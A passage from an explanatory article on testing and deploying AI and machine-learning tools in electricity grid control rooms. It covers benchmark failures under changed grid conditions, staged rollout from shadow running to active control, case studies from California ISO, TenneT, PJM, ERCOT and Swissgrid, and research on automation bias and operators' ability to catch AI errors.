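In *ML-OPF-Bench*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tested models that set each power plant's output to meet demand cheaply within the grid's limits. They trained the models on 10,000 solved examples for a 118-node grid. In familiar conditions, the highest-ranked neural network's plant outputs differed from the correct ones by 0.306% on average. On a heavily loaded, congested version of the grid, the error was 87.063%. Models that had been penalized in training for breaking physical limits also failed.

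Only methods that followed the prediction with conventional optimization kept violations low. They did better partly because the optimizer received the congested grid's new limits and the neural networks did not. The comparison therefore overstates how much worse the networks are at solving the problem, but it does show a risk in using one after the limits change. On ordinary cases, the extra optimization took about half a second, which hardly matters for a decision made every five minutes.

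Line outages are difficult for a similar reason. In the earlier two-line example, the same demand puts all the power on the southern line if the northern one is out. *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (2026) explains that an outage changes the relationship the model has learned, even when its inputs follow the same pattern as before. Telling the model which line is out may not be enough if it never trained on that outage.

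Training for safety helps but doesn't prevent the decline. Pan and colleagues trained an agent to schedule 54 power plants as cheaply as possible and another that also received penalties for overloaded lines and low reserves. They then tested both under stress:

| Conditions | Overload rate, cost only | Overload rate, with safety penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 36% | 6% |
| Demand 15% higher | 41% | 9% |
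| Line limits 15% lower | 49% | 16% |

The safer agent did better in every row, at more than twice the operating cost. Its overload rate still nearly tripled when the line limits fell. Neither result would be acceptable in a control room. Pan and colleagues say that even strong results on their benchmark don't guarantee safe operation of a real grid.

#### Moving to a better simulator

No one can safely repeat these experiments on a live transmission grid, but researchers can move an AI from a simple, fast simulator to a more realistic one. *LLM-Based Hierarchical Coordinated Control with Continuation-Aware Policy Learning* (2026) does this for a virtual power plant, a group of small generators and batteries that one company manages together. The simple simulator treats the grid as a single node, and the realistic one models it in more detail. After the move, operating costs rose by 8.38%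 with a language model in control and by 11.94% with a reinforcement-learning agent.

The agent was slightly cheaper than the language model in the fast simulator but more expensive in the realistic one. A company that compared the two only in the fast simulator could have bought the wrong product.

#### Evidence that some systems transfer well

Some controllers perform better on unfamiliar grids. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, an agent with a safety filter was trained on a 14-node grid and then survived an average of 190.2 out of 200 steps on a grid it had never seen. This is encouraging, but the test had only 20 episodes, and the average implies that at least one ended early. Even if only one did, the true failure rate could be as high as 22%.

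Subrahmanyam and Choudhary found no consistent loss in performance when they changed the layout of the grid, added local generation or increased the load. The five language models they tested had not trained on the benchmark's cases, so the original grid was no more familiar to them than the changed ones. Bad information did more harm. On a scale where 0 matches the best plan found and 1 is no better than doing nothing, one model's score worsened from 0.065 with complete reports to 0.158 with sparse and unreliable ones.

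These averages don't show the worst cases. All five models matched the best plan in at least half of their runs, but in the worst 5% they scored 0.81 or higher, which is close to the score for doing nothing. The models were small, and larger ones may do better.

### The case for simulation

Simulation is often the only safe way to see a rare failure. NERC made this point about the old inverter-based plants. To find out how they behave in a large disturbance, owners would have to stress them on purpose, which could itself endanger the grid. Similarly, no operator would cut two major lines in January to test how an AI responds.

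Rejecting a system also takes far less evidence than approving one. Suppose a company tolerates failures in at most 1% of storms, and the AI fails in 3 of the first 10. With 95% confidence, the true failure rate is at least 8.7%, so the company can stop the test. A failure may come from a fault in the simulator, but the company should attribute it to the AI until engineers can show what is wrong with the simulation.

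There is strong reason to require simulation, but only weak reason to treat a pass as permission to operate. Butler and Finelli made a similar argument about software in general while working at NASA. Their paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* concludes that statistical testing cannot establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs, because it would take far too many tests.

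### Evidence that narrows the gap

The company can first test the simulator itself. Engineers give it the starting conditions of a real disturbance that they left out when building the simulator, then compare its output with recordings of the event. If the simulated solar farms keep running where the real ones disconnected, the AI's earlier passes in that kind of event are weak evidence that it would handle a real one.

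No simulator will match every event, so the AI should also be tested on many plausible versions of the grid. For the voltage assistant, the team could vary the line data by 5%, let some solar farms disconnect and delay some readings. If the assistant passes on 49 of 50 versions, the one failure gives engineers something specific to measure on the real grid.

Better information can also recover some of the lost performance. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) tests trained agents under more variable demand than in their training. The agents completed 45 of 50 runs with demand forecasts, 48 with forecasts corrected by measurements, and 49 with the true values. The differences are small, but *Sim2Signal* (2026) reports a similar pattern for traffic signal controllers. Most of their recovery came from estimating what had changed,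 such as the true number of vehicles, and less came from training meant to make them insensitive to the change.

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) measures the difference between a simple model and a detailed simulator, then designs a controller that allows for it. The method gives a probabilistic guarantee for the detailed simulator, but the guarantee does not cover differences between that simulator and the real grid.

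The company should also record the conditions the tests covered and stop relying on the AI outside them. Al-Refai and colleagues cite ISO 21448, a car-safety standard that emphasizes detecting when a system has left its intended conditions and switching to a safe fallback. For example, if the voltage assistant was tested with solar output up to 40% of demand, it should switch to advisory mode at 41%.

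Test results also lapse when the system changes. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes that each result should carry an expiry date and a record of the exact configuration tested, including the model, prompts, tools and safeguards. Changing one part would then invalidate only the results that depend on that part. Nobody has yet tested whether this leads to better decisions, but it would at least prevent a company from using a test of an old model as evidence about a new one.

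An independent physics check can make safety depend less on the AI's own failure rate. In Subrahmanyam and Choudhary's tests, such a check rejected 15,706 proposed actions, 96.4% of which would have broken a physical limit, and let no unsafe action through. If a check stops 99 of every 100 bad requests, about one of the 105 possible failures a year would reach the equipment.

To show that a gate is this good, a company would need to see it stop 299 consecutive bad requests that resemble the AI's real mistakes. The check in the FLARE tests also had access to the true state of the simulated grid, which no real gate has. On a real grid, a faulty instrument or a wrong grid model could cause both the AI and the gate to err at the same time.

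Shadow running avoids some of these problems because the data come from the real grid. A full year gives 105,120 decisions to examine but includes only one winter. Shadow running also can't show how the grid would have responded to the AI's actions.

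## Bringing a tested system into a live control room

To find out how the real grid responds to an AI's suggestions, a company eventually has to let people act on them, starting with a few operators. A tool can pass through up to four stages: shadow running, an advisory pilot, advisory use on every shift and, rarely, active control within fixed limits. CISA and its partners leave the conditions for each move to the owner. A company might choose these for the voltage assistant (the numbers are illustrations):

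| Stage | Evidence needed to go on | Who decides | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Twelve weeks of live data with no harmful suggestion, and voltage control at least as good as the operators' | Control room manager | A harmful suggestion, or bad data that the assistant treats as good |
| Advisory pilot with four operators | 500 suggestions, each followed up, and operators who catch planted errors | The manager and an engineer from outside the project | An operator follows a harmful suggestion |
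| Advisory use on all shifts | A full year, named maintenance staff and a rehearsed fallback | Head of operations, with the safety department's consent | Model drift, or an update that nobody has tested |
| Active control within limits | A fresh review every six months | An executive, with the safety department's consent | Any action outside the limits, a missed alarm or a major change to the grid |

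Several people should have to agree before the assistant moves to the next stage, but any operator who distrusts it should be able to return it to the previous stage at any hour, without calling a manager or proving a fault. If the operator is wrong, the company loses only a few days of the assistant's help.

### From silent trial to limited control

During shadow running, software records the assistant's suggestions but hides them from operators. If operators saw the suggestions, they might follow some, and the company could no longer compare the assistant with people working alone.

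One decision every five minutes adds up to 24,192 over twelve weeks. In most of them, both the operator and the assistant leave the set-point alone. Suppose they differ in 600. The operator may have been busy with something else, so a difference doesn't necessarily mean the assistant was wrong. Engineers can judge which choice was better without knowing who made it. They should also check some cases where the operator and assistant agreed, because a faulty instrument can mislead both.

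This comparison works for only one step at a time. If the assistant would have raised the voltage at 9:00 but the operator did not, its 9:05 suggestion responds to the grid as the operator left it. To judge the assistant's performance over a whole morning, engineers have to copy the recorded 9:00 state into a simulator and let the assistant continue from there. The simulator's errors then affect the results again, although the run starts from a real grid state.

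The trial also shows whether the software works at all hours. A tool that is available 99% of the time is out of service for almost 88 hours a year, and those hours may coincide with storms that disrupt the data links.

The share of suggestions that operators accept is the easiest figure to collect in the advisory pilot, but it is a poor measure of the suggestions' quality. If operators accept 450 of 500 suggestions, the acceptance rate is 90%, but later checks might find that they accepted 8 of the 10 harmful ones. The team has to follow up every suggestion to learn this, and should ask operators why they rejected the ones they did. It should also include some operators who doubt the tool, because volunteers are often enthusiasts.

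Once the tool is in advisory use on all shifts, some of the people using it won't have chosen it, and on some nights no developer will be in the building. The company should keep its older checks during this stage. Removing a check is a separate decision, because the tool's risk rating may depend on that check.

A good advisory record supports active control only for the same actions in the same conditions. If engineers have checked 1,000 suggestions and found none harmful, the harmful rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the 3/n rule, or about 11 harmful actions a year at ten actions a day. An operator might have stopped some of these during advisory use, but under active control only the gate can stop them. The company could therefore start with a narrower voltage band than the tests covered, and only on day shifts.

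### Drift, updates and withdrawal

Model drift can begin even after a successful pilot. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. Its weekday peak demand fell by an average of 10.4% between March and May 2020, when Covid restrictions began, according to Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024) in *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*. A forecast based on normal demand would have been more than a tenth too high.

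Nobody would miss an error that large. Walter and colleagues are more concerned about gradual decline, because it is hard to say at what point staff should retrain a model or fall back on another system. One standard statistical method adds up the excess error from day to day:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + e_t - k)$$

Here $e_t$ is the day's forecast error and $k$ is the error the company tolerates. Suppose the forecaster's error averaged 2% in tests, the company tolerates 2.5%, and an alarm sounds when $C$ reaches 5. If the error rises to 3% and stays there, $C$ grows by half a point a day and the alarm sounds after ten days. One bad day at 4% adds only 1.5, which disappears after a few normal days. An error the size of the Covid error would set off the alarm on the first day.

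This works for forecasts, but when nobody follows a suggestion, there is no correct answer to compare it with. For the voltage assistant, the team can track how often the gate and the operators reject its requests and how many readings fall outside the tested range. It can also rerun a fixed set of cases every week, which would reveal changes in the software but not in the grid.

Forecasts from several models can provide an earlier warning. ERCOT averages the forecasts of seven machine-learning models to predict how much energy is left in the batteries on its grid, and uses an additional neural network in some extreme weather. If forecasts that normally agree differed widely, staff could investigate before the actual figures came in.

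A live system needs people to maintain it and respond to its warnings. At PJM, a team of volunteers found that a machine-learning model predicted the power exchanged with some neighbouring grids exceptionally well. PJM planned to use the model but ended the project because it had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain it. Another PJM tool looked for unusual bids in one of its markets. Its charts stopped working properly when the market data changed, and analysts had no procedure for responding to unusual bids anyway. A company should therefore fund maintenance before it approves a pilot.

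#### What counts as an update

An update can change an AI's behaviour even when the underlying model stays the same. California ISO's assistant, which OATI sells under the name Genie, retrieves passages from operating procedures and past requests before it answers, so its answers may change when staff revise a procedure. Staff should retest the answers that depend on any new or revised document, and repeat the whole set of tests if the language model is replaced. The new version can then run in shadow beside the old one, which should remain available in case the new one fails. If the vendor hosts the software, the contract has to let the company delay an update until testing is finished.

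Testing each part separately isn't enough. If a report needs correct work from four agents, each right 98% of the time with independent errors, only about 92% of reports will be fully correct.

Companies should withdraw some tools for good. PJM tried to use machine learning to find which outage tickets involved switching on new equipment. Doing this by hand was slow and error-prone, but each company wrote its tickets differently, and the text needed so much preparation that PJM left the job to people. It may also make sense to withdraw a tool if it keeps being sent back to an earlier stage or if a conventional program works as well. The company then has to revoke the tool's access, find everyone who relied on its output, and make sure they can work without it.

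### Control rooms where people act on the advice

Genie handles much the same kind of text that PJM's project could not handle. OATI vice president Abhimanyu Thakur told Latitude Media that the company met with more than 200 California ISO staff over several months before building it. One agent uses California ISO's own dictionary to pick out keywords in maintenance requests and their free-text notes. Another finds past outages with similar equipment, locations and procedures, and others write the nightly summaries. The models run in OATI's data centres, where California ISO's data was already stored.

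An operator can also ask Genie questions, such as which maintenance requests could limit tomorrow's use of Path 66, the lines between California and Oregon. California ISO explains that Genie's answers cite past requests, operating procedures and public price data. These references help a reviewer catch invented claims but not omissions, because a conflict that Genie missed has no reference to check.

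A reviewer still approves each request, with the control room's contingency analysis as a second check. Any new use of AI at California ISO needs testing, review and an executive's approval.

In July 2025, operators were still testing individual agents. OATI planned to test them in parallel next and connect them to the outage software by December. California ISO listed the pilot among its control centre upgrades for 2025, and OATI says the agents now run in production every night. The trade outlet GovTech reported that California ISO's officials would set the criteria for success. Neither organisation appears to have published those criteria or an error rate, so the public evidence is mainly OATI's own figures on speed.

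California ISO also chose time as its first measure for the pilot, which required a baseline of how long reviews took without Genie. But review time falls both when the software finds the right document quickly and when the reviewer stops reading it. California ISO could tell the two apart by also counting conflicts found only after approval, both before and after it introduced Genie.

#### GridOptions at TenneT

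TenneT runs the Dutch high-voltage grid and a large part of Germany's. Its GridOptions tool helps Dutch operators relieve overloaded lines by changing how lines connect inside substations. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version for an area with nine adjustable substations, where new solar parks have changed the flow of power. The tool receives TenneT's grid model and forecasts of the next day's production and consumption.

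The software first runs a fast, approximate power-flow calculation for every permitted arrangement of the substations at every time of day, including cases where a single component is lost. It keeps the arrangements that avoid overloads for long periods. It then treats the day as a map on which each point is one arrangement at one time, and each move between points carries a penalty based on line loadings and the amount of switching. A shortest-path algorithm finds the route through the day with the lowest total penalty.

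The best plan depends on the weights. If only switching matters, it leaves the grid as it is, but if only line loading matters, it may involve frequent switching. The software therefore tries many sets of weights, groups similar plans and keeps about 20 to 30 for a full power-flow calculation in the simulator that TenneT's operators already use. The software does not learn from data. Viebahn and colleagues list artificial intelligence as a keyword but mention machine learning only as a possible way to speed up later versions.

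TenneT simplified the tool for live use because the full search took too long and operators would have had to understand a set of unfamiliar plans every evening. Instead, they see a fixed shortlist, which the software checks against each new forecast. Engineers search for better plans offline and update the list about once a month, after reviewing the candidates with operators. An operator decides whether to use a plan on a given day. If the forecast is wrong, the chosen plan may not prevent the overload. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, describes mismatches between forecast and actual conditions as one reason operators have to react under pressure.

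Simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10–20%, and they were also significantly better than plans operators often considered. Viebahn and colleagues left a detailed analysis of many congested days for a separate article. They don't report how often operators followed the advice or how often a plan failed.

*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) reports that GridOptions was in use by April 2026 but still gave advice in one direction only. An operator could not, for instance, tell it to keep one substation fixed and search again. Koster and colleagues designed a version that would allow this. After an unexpected line failure, the operator could limit the search to one region and five minutes. The design is based on sessions with operators and does not yet have a record in live use.

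Faster computing could remove one of the two reasons for the shortlist. TenneT has built another platform that cuts grid security calculations from minutes to seconds, according to LF Energy's *Grid Security at Scale* (2026). But operators would still need time to understand a new plan.

NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, reports that 13 transmission companies in Europe, Asia and the United States partly use similar tools. It cites savings of up to $100 million, but found that none of the tools could handle line limits, voltage and stability automatically, accurately and at scale. Only a few companies have begun to add machine learning.

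#### PJM and ERCOT

PJM would keep people in charge even of tools that tested well. After a severe storm in 2022, PJM had to order a local utility to disconnect customers to prevent a wider blackout. Researchers later tested a method that works out how much demand to disconnect and uses machine learning to suggest which local lines to cut. PJM's staff said that if they adopted it, an operator would still have to verify the plan before sending it. PJM has also tried a chatbot that searches its manuals. The chatbot was imperfect but useful, and its wrong answers matter less as long as staff check the manual itself.

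In Texas, ERCOT's forecasting tools cover batteries and large consumers that can adjust their demand. The software updates its forecasts every hour, and they cover the next two hours in five-minute steps and the next day and week in hourly steps. The tools give staff information but don't operate equipment. In 2025, ERCOT was also developing a machine-learning tool to find errors in market prices. The existing rule-based check could miss some problems for more than six months, so conventional software isn't a perfect safeguard either.

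### Control rooms where software acts

Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's high-voltage grid, has gone further. When production and consumption differ, its software orders power plants to raise or lower their output without anyone approving each order. According to Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot*, the AI monitors the balance, evaluates the data and chooses the most favourable market. The AI first uses reserves that operators used to order by hand, and saves the faster, automatic reserves for critical situations. Operators watch the grid and regularly check the results.

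Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations* recounts the autopilot's history from the company's side. The autopilot started as an advisory tool. Operators who had done the job for decades asked why a machine should suddenly do it better, and they hardly used the prototype, partly because it took too much time. Swissgrid then brought interns into the control centre to help increase its use. At a joint meeting, the teams decided to simply try full automation, and they put it into operation between January and May 2025.

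The story shows that when operators ignore a tool during an advisory pilot, managers can't tell whether its advice is bad or its screen is inconvenient. Interns can work around the inconvenience, but their use of the tool doesn't show that experienced operators agreed with its advice. Steiner doesn't say how low the software's error rate had to be before it could act alone.

Swissgrid (2026) reports that procurement costs, excluding some items, fell from 684.5 million Swiss francs in 2024 to 462.6 million in 2025. It attributes the drop mainly to better procurement and the autopilot. But these costs include power bought to replace losses on the lines, and prices change from year to year, so the autopilot could account for much less than the full drop of 222 million. Elsewhere, Swissgrid says the autopilot has saved tens of millions. Neither figure measures how often the autopilot ordered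 the wrong amount or operators stepped in.

Whether this breaks the rule depends on the state of the grid, because balancing is repetitive work but not always low-stakes. On a normal day, automatic reserves should cover a bad order and the next order can correct it, so the mistake mostly costs money. If reserves are already scarce, the same mistake could leave too little to cover the failure of a large plant. The autopilot also goes beyond the advice from CISA and its partners to limit active control, but Swissgrid had it running months before they published it, and Switzerland wasn't among the countries involved.

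Other companies automate similar work with conventional optimization. Britain's Open Balancing Platform, in service since December 2023, selects batteries and small power plants, and a control room engineer can send them hundreds of instructions at once. In France, each of RTE's local controllers monitors one zone of the grid and can reduce wind or solar output before a line overloads. Each controller uses a model of its zone to calculate its actions. Since March 2025, the Nordic grid companies have used an optimization program to activate balancing offers automatically every 15 minutes.

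None of these three needs machine learning to choose an action. But a program that selects balancing offers needs an estimate of how large the imbalance will be, which a company could get from a learned forecast. The forecast would then determine orders that nobody approves individually, and a company that checked only the conventional program issuing them would miss that AI was involved.

### What people still decide

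| System | Learns from data | Who acts | What can catch an error | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie, California | Yes, language models | A reviewer approves each request | The reviewer, then contingency analysis | Processing times from the vendor |
| GridOptions, Netherlands | No, in the first version | An operator picks a plan | Full power-flow calculation and the operator | Often 10–20% less loading on congested lines |
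| PJM's plan for disconnecting customers | Partly | An operator would verify the plan | The operator | Successful tests, no live use reported |
| ERCOT's battery forecasts | Yes | Staff use the forecast | Comparison with actual values | Sample forecasts |
| Optimizer Autopilot, Switzerland | Swissgrid calls it AI but does not describe its training | The software | Automatic reserves and later checks by operators | Lower costs, no error rate |

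In the advisory cases, people still approve maintenance, choose how to reconfigure substations and decide whether to disconnect customers. Those decisions are relatively infrequent and can put a crew or a city at risk. The first task companies have automated is balancing, where decisions are frequent and a later order can often correct an earlier one. Whether a system uses machine learning doesn't explain the difference, since GridOptions uses none and still needs an operator, while Swissgrid's AI acts without one.

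Grids already switch some equipment automatically. Idaho National Laboratory's *Transmission Topology Optimization* points to special protection schemes, which respond to particular failures with actions that engineers have defined in advance. The newer tools search for a response to the grid's current state, and in the US Energy Department's design they recommend it to an operator.

### How permissions widen

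An advisory tool can gain authority because operators nearly always agree with it. Before removing the approval step, the company should work out what each rejected suggestion would have done. Suppose operators approve 990 of 1,000 suggestions and each review takes two minutes. A manager could argue for removing the step because about 33 hours of review changed only ten outcomes. The reviews were still worth the time if one of the ten rejected suggestions would have used up the reserve before a freezing night.

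Operators may have stopped checking the AI's suggestions even though the written procedure still requires their approval. If they took 90 seconds to approve a suggestion in the first month and take four seconds a year later, they probably no longer check it. Reviewers who read only the procedure will miss this, so they also need to look at approval times and at whether operators caught deliberately planted errors.

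A tool can also gain influence while remaining advisory. Viebahn and colleagues list possible extensions of GridOptions, including covering a larger area, running closer to real time and proposing changes to power plants' output. Each could be useful, but together they would turn a tool that offers familiar plans the evening before into one that proposes several kinds of action across a large grid and leaves the operator minutes to decide. The tool would still be advisory, but the operator would have much less chance of finding a mistake.

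The voltage assistant used up its plant's reserve in eight steps that each passed a check. Permissions can also widen through small changes that each pass review, if reviewers compare each new version only with the last one. Reviewers should instead compare the proposed permissions with those in force at the last full safety assessment, and repeat that assessment when the combined change exceeds a set limit. For the voltage assistant, they might repeat it whenever the assistant's band has grown by one percentage point in total, it gains a new type of action, or it loses a human approval step.

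Such a review needs a record of what the AI may do, where and at what hours, who approves its actions, and which other safeguards the company assumed would remain. Someone should compare this record with the access rights of the AI's account, because an engineer may have widened them for a test and forgotten to change them back. Permissions could also expire after a year unless someone outside the project renews them. Otherwise, the AI keeps its permissions until someone decides to remove them, even if no one has examined them for years.

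There is a good argument for widening some permissions. Swissgrid's operators often had no time to analyse all the data, and an approval step that people rush through may be worse than automation with well-designed limits. At least the Swiss teams made the change explicitly, so others can question it. The change would be easier to judge if the company published the autopilot's limits and how many times operators corrected it.

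Regulators are starting to ask for some of this information. Utility Dive reports that on 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission gave electricity, gas and water utilities 60 days to describe every use of AI in their operations, along with their policies and procedures for it. If the inventory recorded each tool's permissions and who approves its actions, repeating it a year later could show which advisory tools had begun to act on their own.

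## Keeping operators able to catch the AI's errors

Genie in California and PJM's plan for disconnecting customers both rely on a person to notice when the software is wrong. Long before language models existed, psychologists were studying how often people catch such errors, mostly in process plants, cockpits and laboratories, and much of what they found is discouraging.

### Bainbridge's argument

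Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic account in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). It describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to replace them. The designer automates every task that can be specified in advance and leaves the operator the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. The operator also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that automation removes the practice that prepares people for this work.

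An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has only monitored the plant for years may perform like a beginner. Yet operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, and they then need more skill than usual.

Operators also forget knowledge they rarely use, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. On a grid, someone who has rerouted power by hand for 20 years may sense that a suggestion will cause trouble two substations away, while a recruit who has only ever approved suggestions may miss the problem.

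Operators who control a process keep an up-to-date picture of it in their heads, including what they expect to happen next. Researchers call this situation awareness. Manual operators used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it up. People who only watch the process have less of it, which matters most when they suddenly have to take over.

Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Alarms therefore have to detect problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

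Her most serious objection concerns approval. If a company installs a computer because it weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person cannot check in real time whether its decisions are right, only whether they look acceptable. For example, an operator can see that a proposed switching action breaks no limit, but not whether it is the best of 70,000 possible actions.

This objection is weaker for grid recommendations than for the continuous control Bainbridge had in mind, because a power-flow calculation can test a proposal without repeating the AI's search, and the remedy often only needs to be acceptable. The objection still applies fully to errors the calculation can't reveal, such as a wrong breaker position in the grid model or a crew still working on the line.

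### Whether more automation makes failures worse

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarizes a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared different degrees of automation. For instance, an alarm that also advises a response has a higher degree of automation than one that only reports the problem, as *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* explains.

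With more automation, people performed better and had less to do as long as the software worked. When it failed, they performed worse and were less aware of what was happening. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 in routine work and −0.34 after people had to resume the task by hand. These correlations compare rankings, so they show how consistently performance changed but not by how much.

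The pattern was strongest when the automation went from analysing a situation to choosing an action. At that step, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, although this figure seems to come from only two experiments. This suggests that a company should let software find an overloaded power line but let the operator choose the remedy.

In an older experiment, however, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people who let the software choose the action had a lighter workload and better awareness. They recovered less well from a failure when the software also carried out the task. If this holds in control rooms, operators who enter each switching step themselves should recover better than those who approve a sequence and let software execute it.

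Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only 4 of the 18 experiments in this research had participants other than students. Only one of those four measured how people performed after resuming manual work. It tested air traffic controllers and found no effect.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) analyses an experiment in which licensed nuclear crews followed procedures in a full-scale simulator with different degrees of automation. As automation increased, the crews' awareness improved and they handled failures no worse.

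Wickens and colleagues replied that the failures were in the plant, such as a valve that would not close, while the support software kept working. The experiment therefore tested whether working software helps people deal with plant failures. They also criticized the awareness measure, for which crews were asked which readings were important rather than what the readings were. Each condition had only eight crews, and the crews' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect.

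The point about the support software is decisive for anyone who relies on people to oversee AI. The nuclear experiment is good evidence that trained crews can stay alert alongside reliable automation, but it doesn't show whether they would catch a wrong instruction from it. The meta-analysis doesn't show this either, because its figure for failures comes from complete breakdowns, which are easier to notice than one bad recommendation among many good ones.

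### Accepting wrong advice

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and online participants for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as they made decisions about tutoring. Expertise helped, but when the AI's label was wrong, the tutors still got the answer wrong 66.0% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the online participants. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions.

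Another experiment, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), used 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, where human judgement should be most useful. Showing people the AI's two best answers made them considerably more accurate when the AI was right, but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. People who saw its incorrect answers adopted them more often than not.

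People can also trust an AI too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research in which judges systematically ignored helpful AI recommendations on bail. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference, which rules out both trusting an AI too much and trusting it too little. An operator who rejects everything will catch every error, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that tests must also measure whether people leave correct output alone.

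The tutors' 66% is not a reliable estimate for a control room, because *AI, Take the Wheel* warns that crowdworkers on unfamiliar tasks reveal little about how experts use AI in work they know well. A grid operator knows the network, can test a proposal in simulation and is responsible for the result. But the operator also works nights and sees the same software give good advice for months, which could make its errors easier to miss.

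### Studies with grid operators

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory method for studying how operators use such recommendations in a replica control room. A single pilot participant worked through seven scenarios on a simulated 118-node grid, with and without an early version of a neural network that recommended remedies. The researchers recorded how long each solution took, how much it changed the grid and which limits it still broke. Questionnaires measured trust and workload, and a chest strap measured the variation between heartbeats, which falls as mental effort rises.

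The participant took longer with the tool in four of the seven scenarios. In one of these, the time rose from 468 to 918 seconds, but the tool apparently led to a better solution, as a score for how much the solution changed the grid fell from 369 to 182.

The participant still had little trust in the tool. In five scenarios, its average rating was between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5, compared with 3.0 to 3.3 for the written procedures. Trust was low because the tool identified places on the grid by number, while operators know substations by name, and because it recommended disconnecting customers too often. The participant solved every scenario without disconnecting any.

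Heartbeat data suggested more mental effort with the tool in at least three scenarios, but the participant's own workload ratings hardly differed. If the heartbeat data are right, a company that only asks its operators how busy they feel could miss the extra effort.

In another scenario, the participant used the tool and found a plan that fixed every violation in the study software. The participant then left out a step on the simulated live grid, convinced that one action would be enough, and a violation remained. Operators can make mistakes even after a plan passes its check, so the control room should compare the actions they enter with that plan.

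The study had only one participant, so these differences may not hold for other operators. The participant also got faster with practice. A repeat of the 468-second scenario without the tool took 150 seconds, so learning could explain more of the differences in time than the tool does. Wenskovitch and colleagues present the results mainly as a demonstration of the method. Their participant distrusted the tool and rejected its bad advice, which doesn't show what an operator would do after a year of good advice.

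#### What Nordic operators expect

In *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (2026), Svensson, Borell and Osvalder surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators. The operators considered automation essential on a less predictable grid, but they worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Past experience with too many tools and outdated systems added to their doubts.

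*Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025) appears to describe the same survey in more detail. Of the respondents, 60% were optimistic about more automated tools, and 60% were dissatisfied with the tools they had. One complained that new tools were full of bugs that took too long to fix. Another wondered whether operators would stay practised in manual procedures or "forget how to do it without automation". Operators who have had poor tools may, at least at first, be more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice.

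The 60% figure represents nine of the 15 people surveyed. Even if the researchers had picked those 15 at random from all Nordic operators, the true share could be anywhere from about 32% to 84%. The survey also measured opinions rather than skills, so it doesn't show whether the operators who worry about losing skills have lost any.

For *Navigating the Future Control Room*, Svensson, Osvalder and Borell (2024) interviewed 16 experts, most of them from nuclear power and three from grid operation. Eleven thought that more automation could turn operators into observers, and six worried about the loss of skills and knowledge. Bainbridge's problem is familiar to people in the industry, but these interviews don't measure how far it has gone.

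### An illustration: 200 recommendations a day

Improving an AI can make human checking less useful, as an invented example shows. Suppose one operator receives 200 recommendations in a 12-hour shift each day. At first 1% of them are wrong, and the operator catches 70% of the errors. The supplier then improves the AI until only 0.1% are wrong. The operator now receives a wrong recommendation about once every five days, pays less attention and catches only 30% of the errors.

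| | Original AI | Improved AI | Improved AI, no human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations a day | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Errors caught a day | 1.4 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Errors that pass a day | 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| Errors that pass a year | 219 | 51 | 73 |
| Hours of checking per error caught | 4.8 | 111 | – |

The improved AI is safer, since 51 errors a year get through instead of 219. But nearly all of the gain comes from the software, and the operator now prevents only 22 errors a year. The 200 checks take two minutes each, or 400 minutes of a 720-minute shift, whether or not there are errors to find. If the operator also simulates each proposal and needs three minutes per check, the checks take 600 minutes.

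Whether 111 hours is too much for one caught error depends, as before, on what the error would have done.

False alarms help explain why attention falls. Suppose the operator wrongly rejects 5% of the good recommendations. With the original AI, the operator would make about 10 mistaken rejections a day while catching 1.4 errors. An operator who keeps finding that the AI was right has good reason to object less often, and will then miss more errors.

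### The case for well-designed support

Supporters of AI assistance reply that a company should judge the operator and the software together. If the two make fewer mistakes than the operator would alone, it may not matter much that the operator has become less vigilant.

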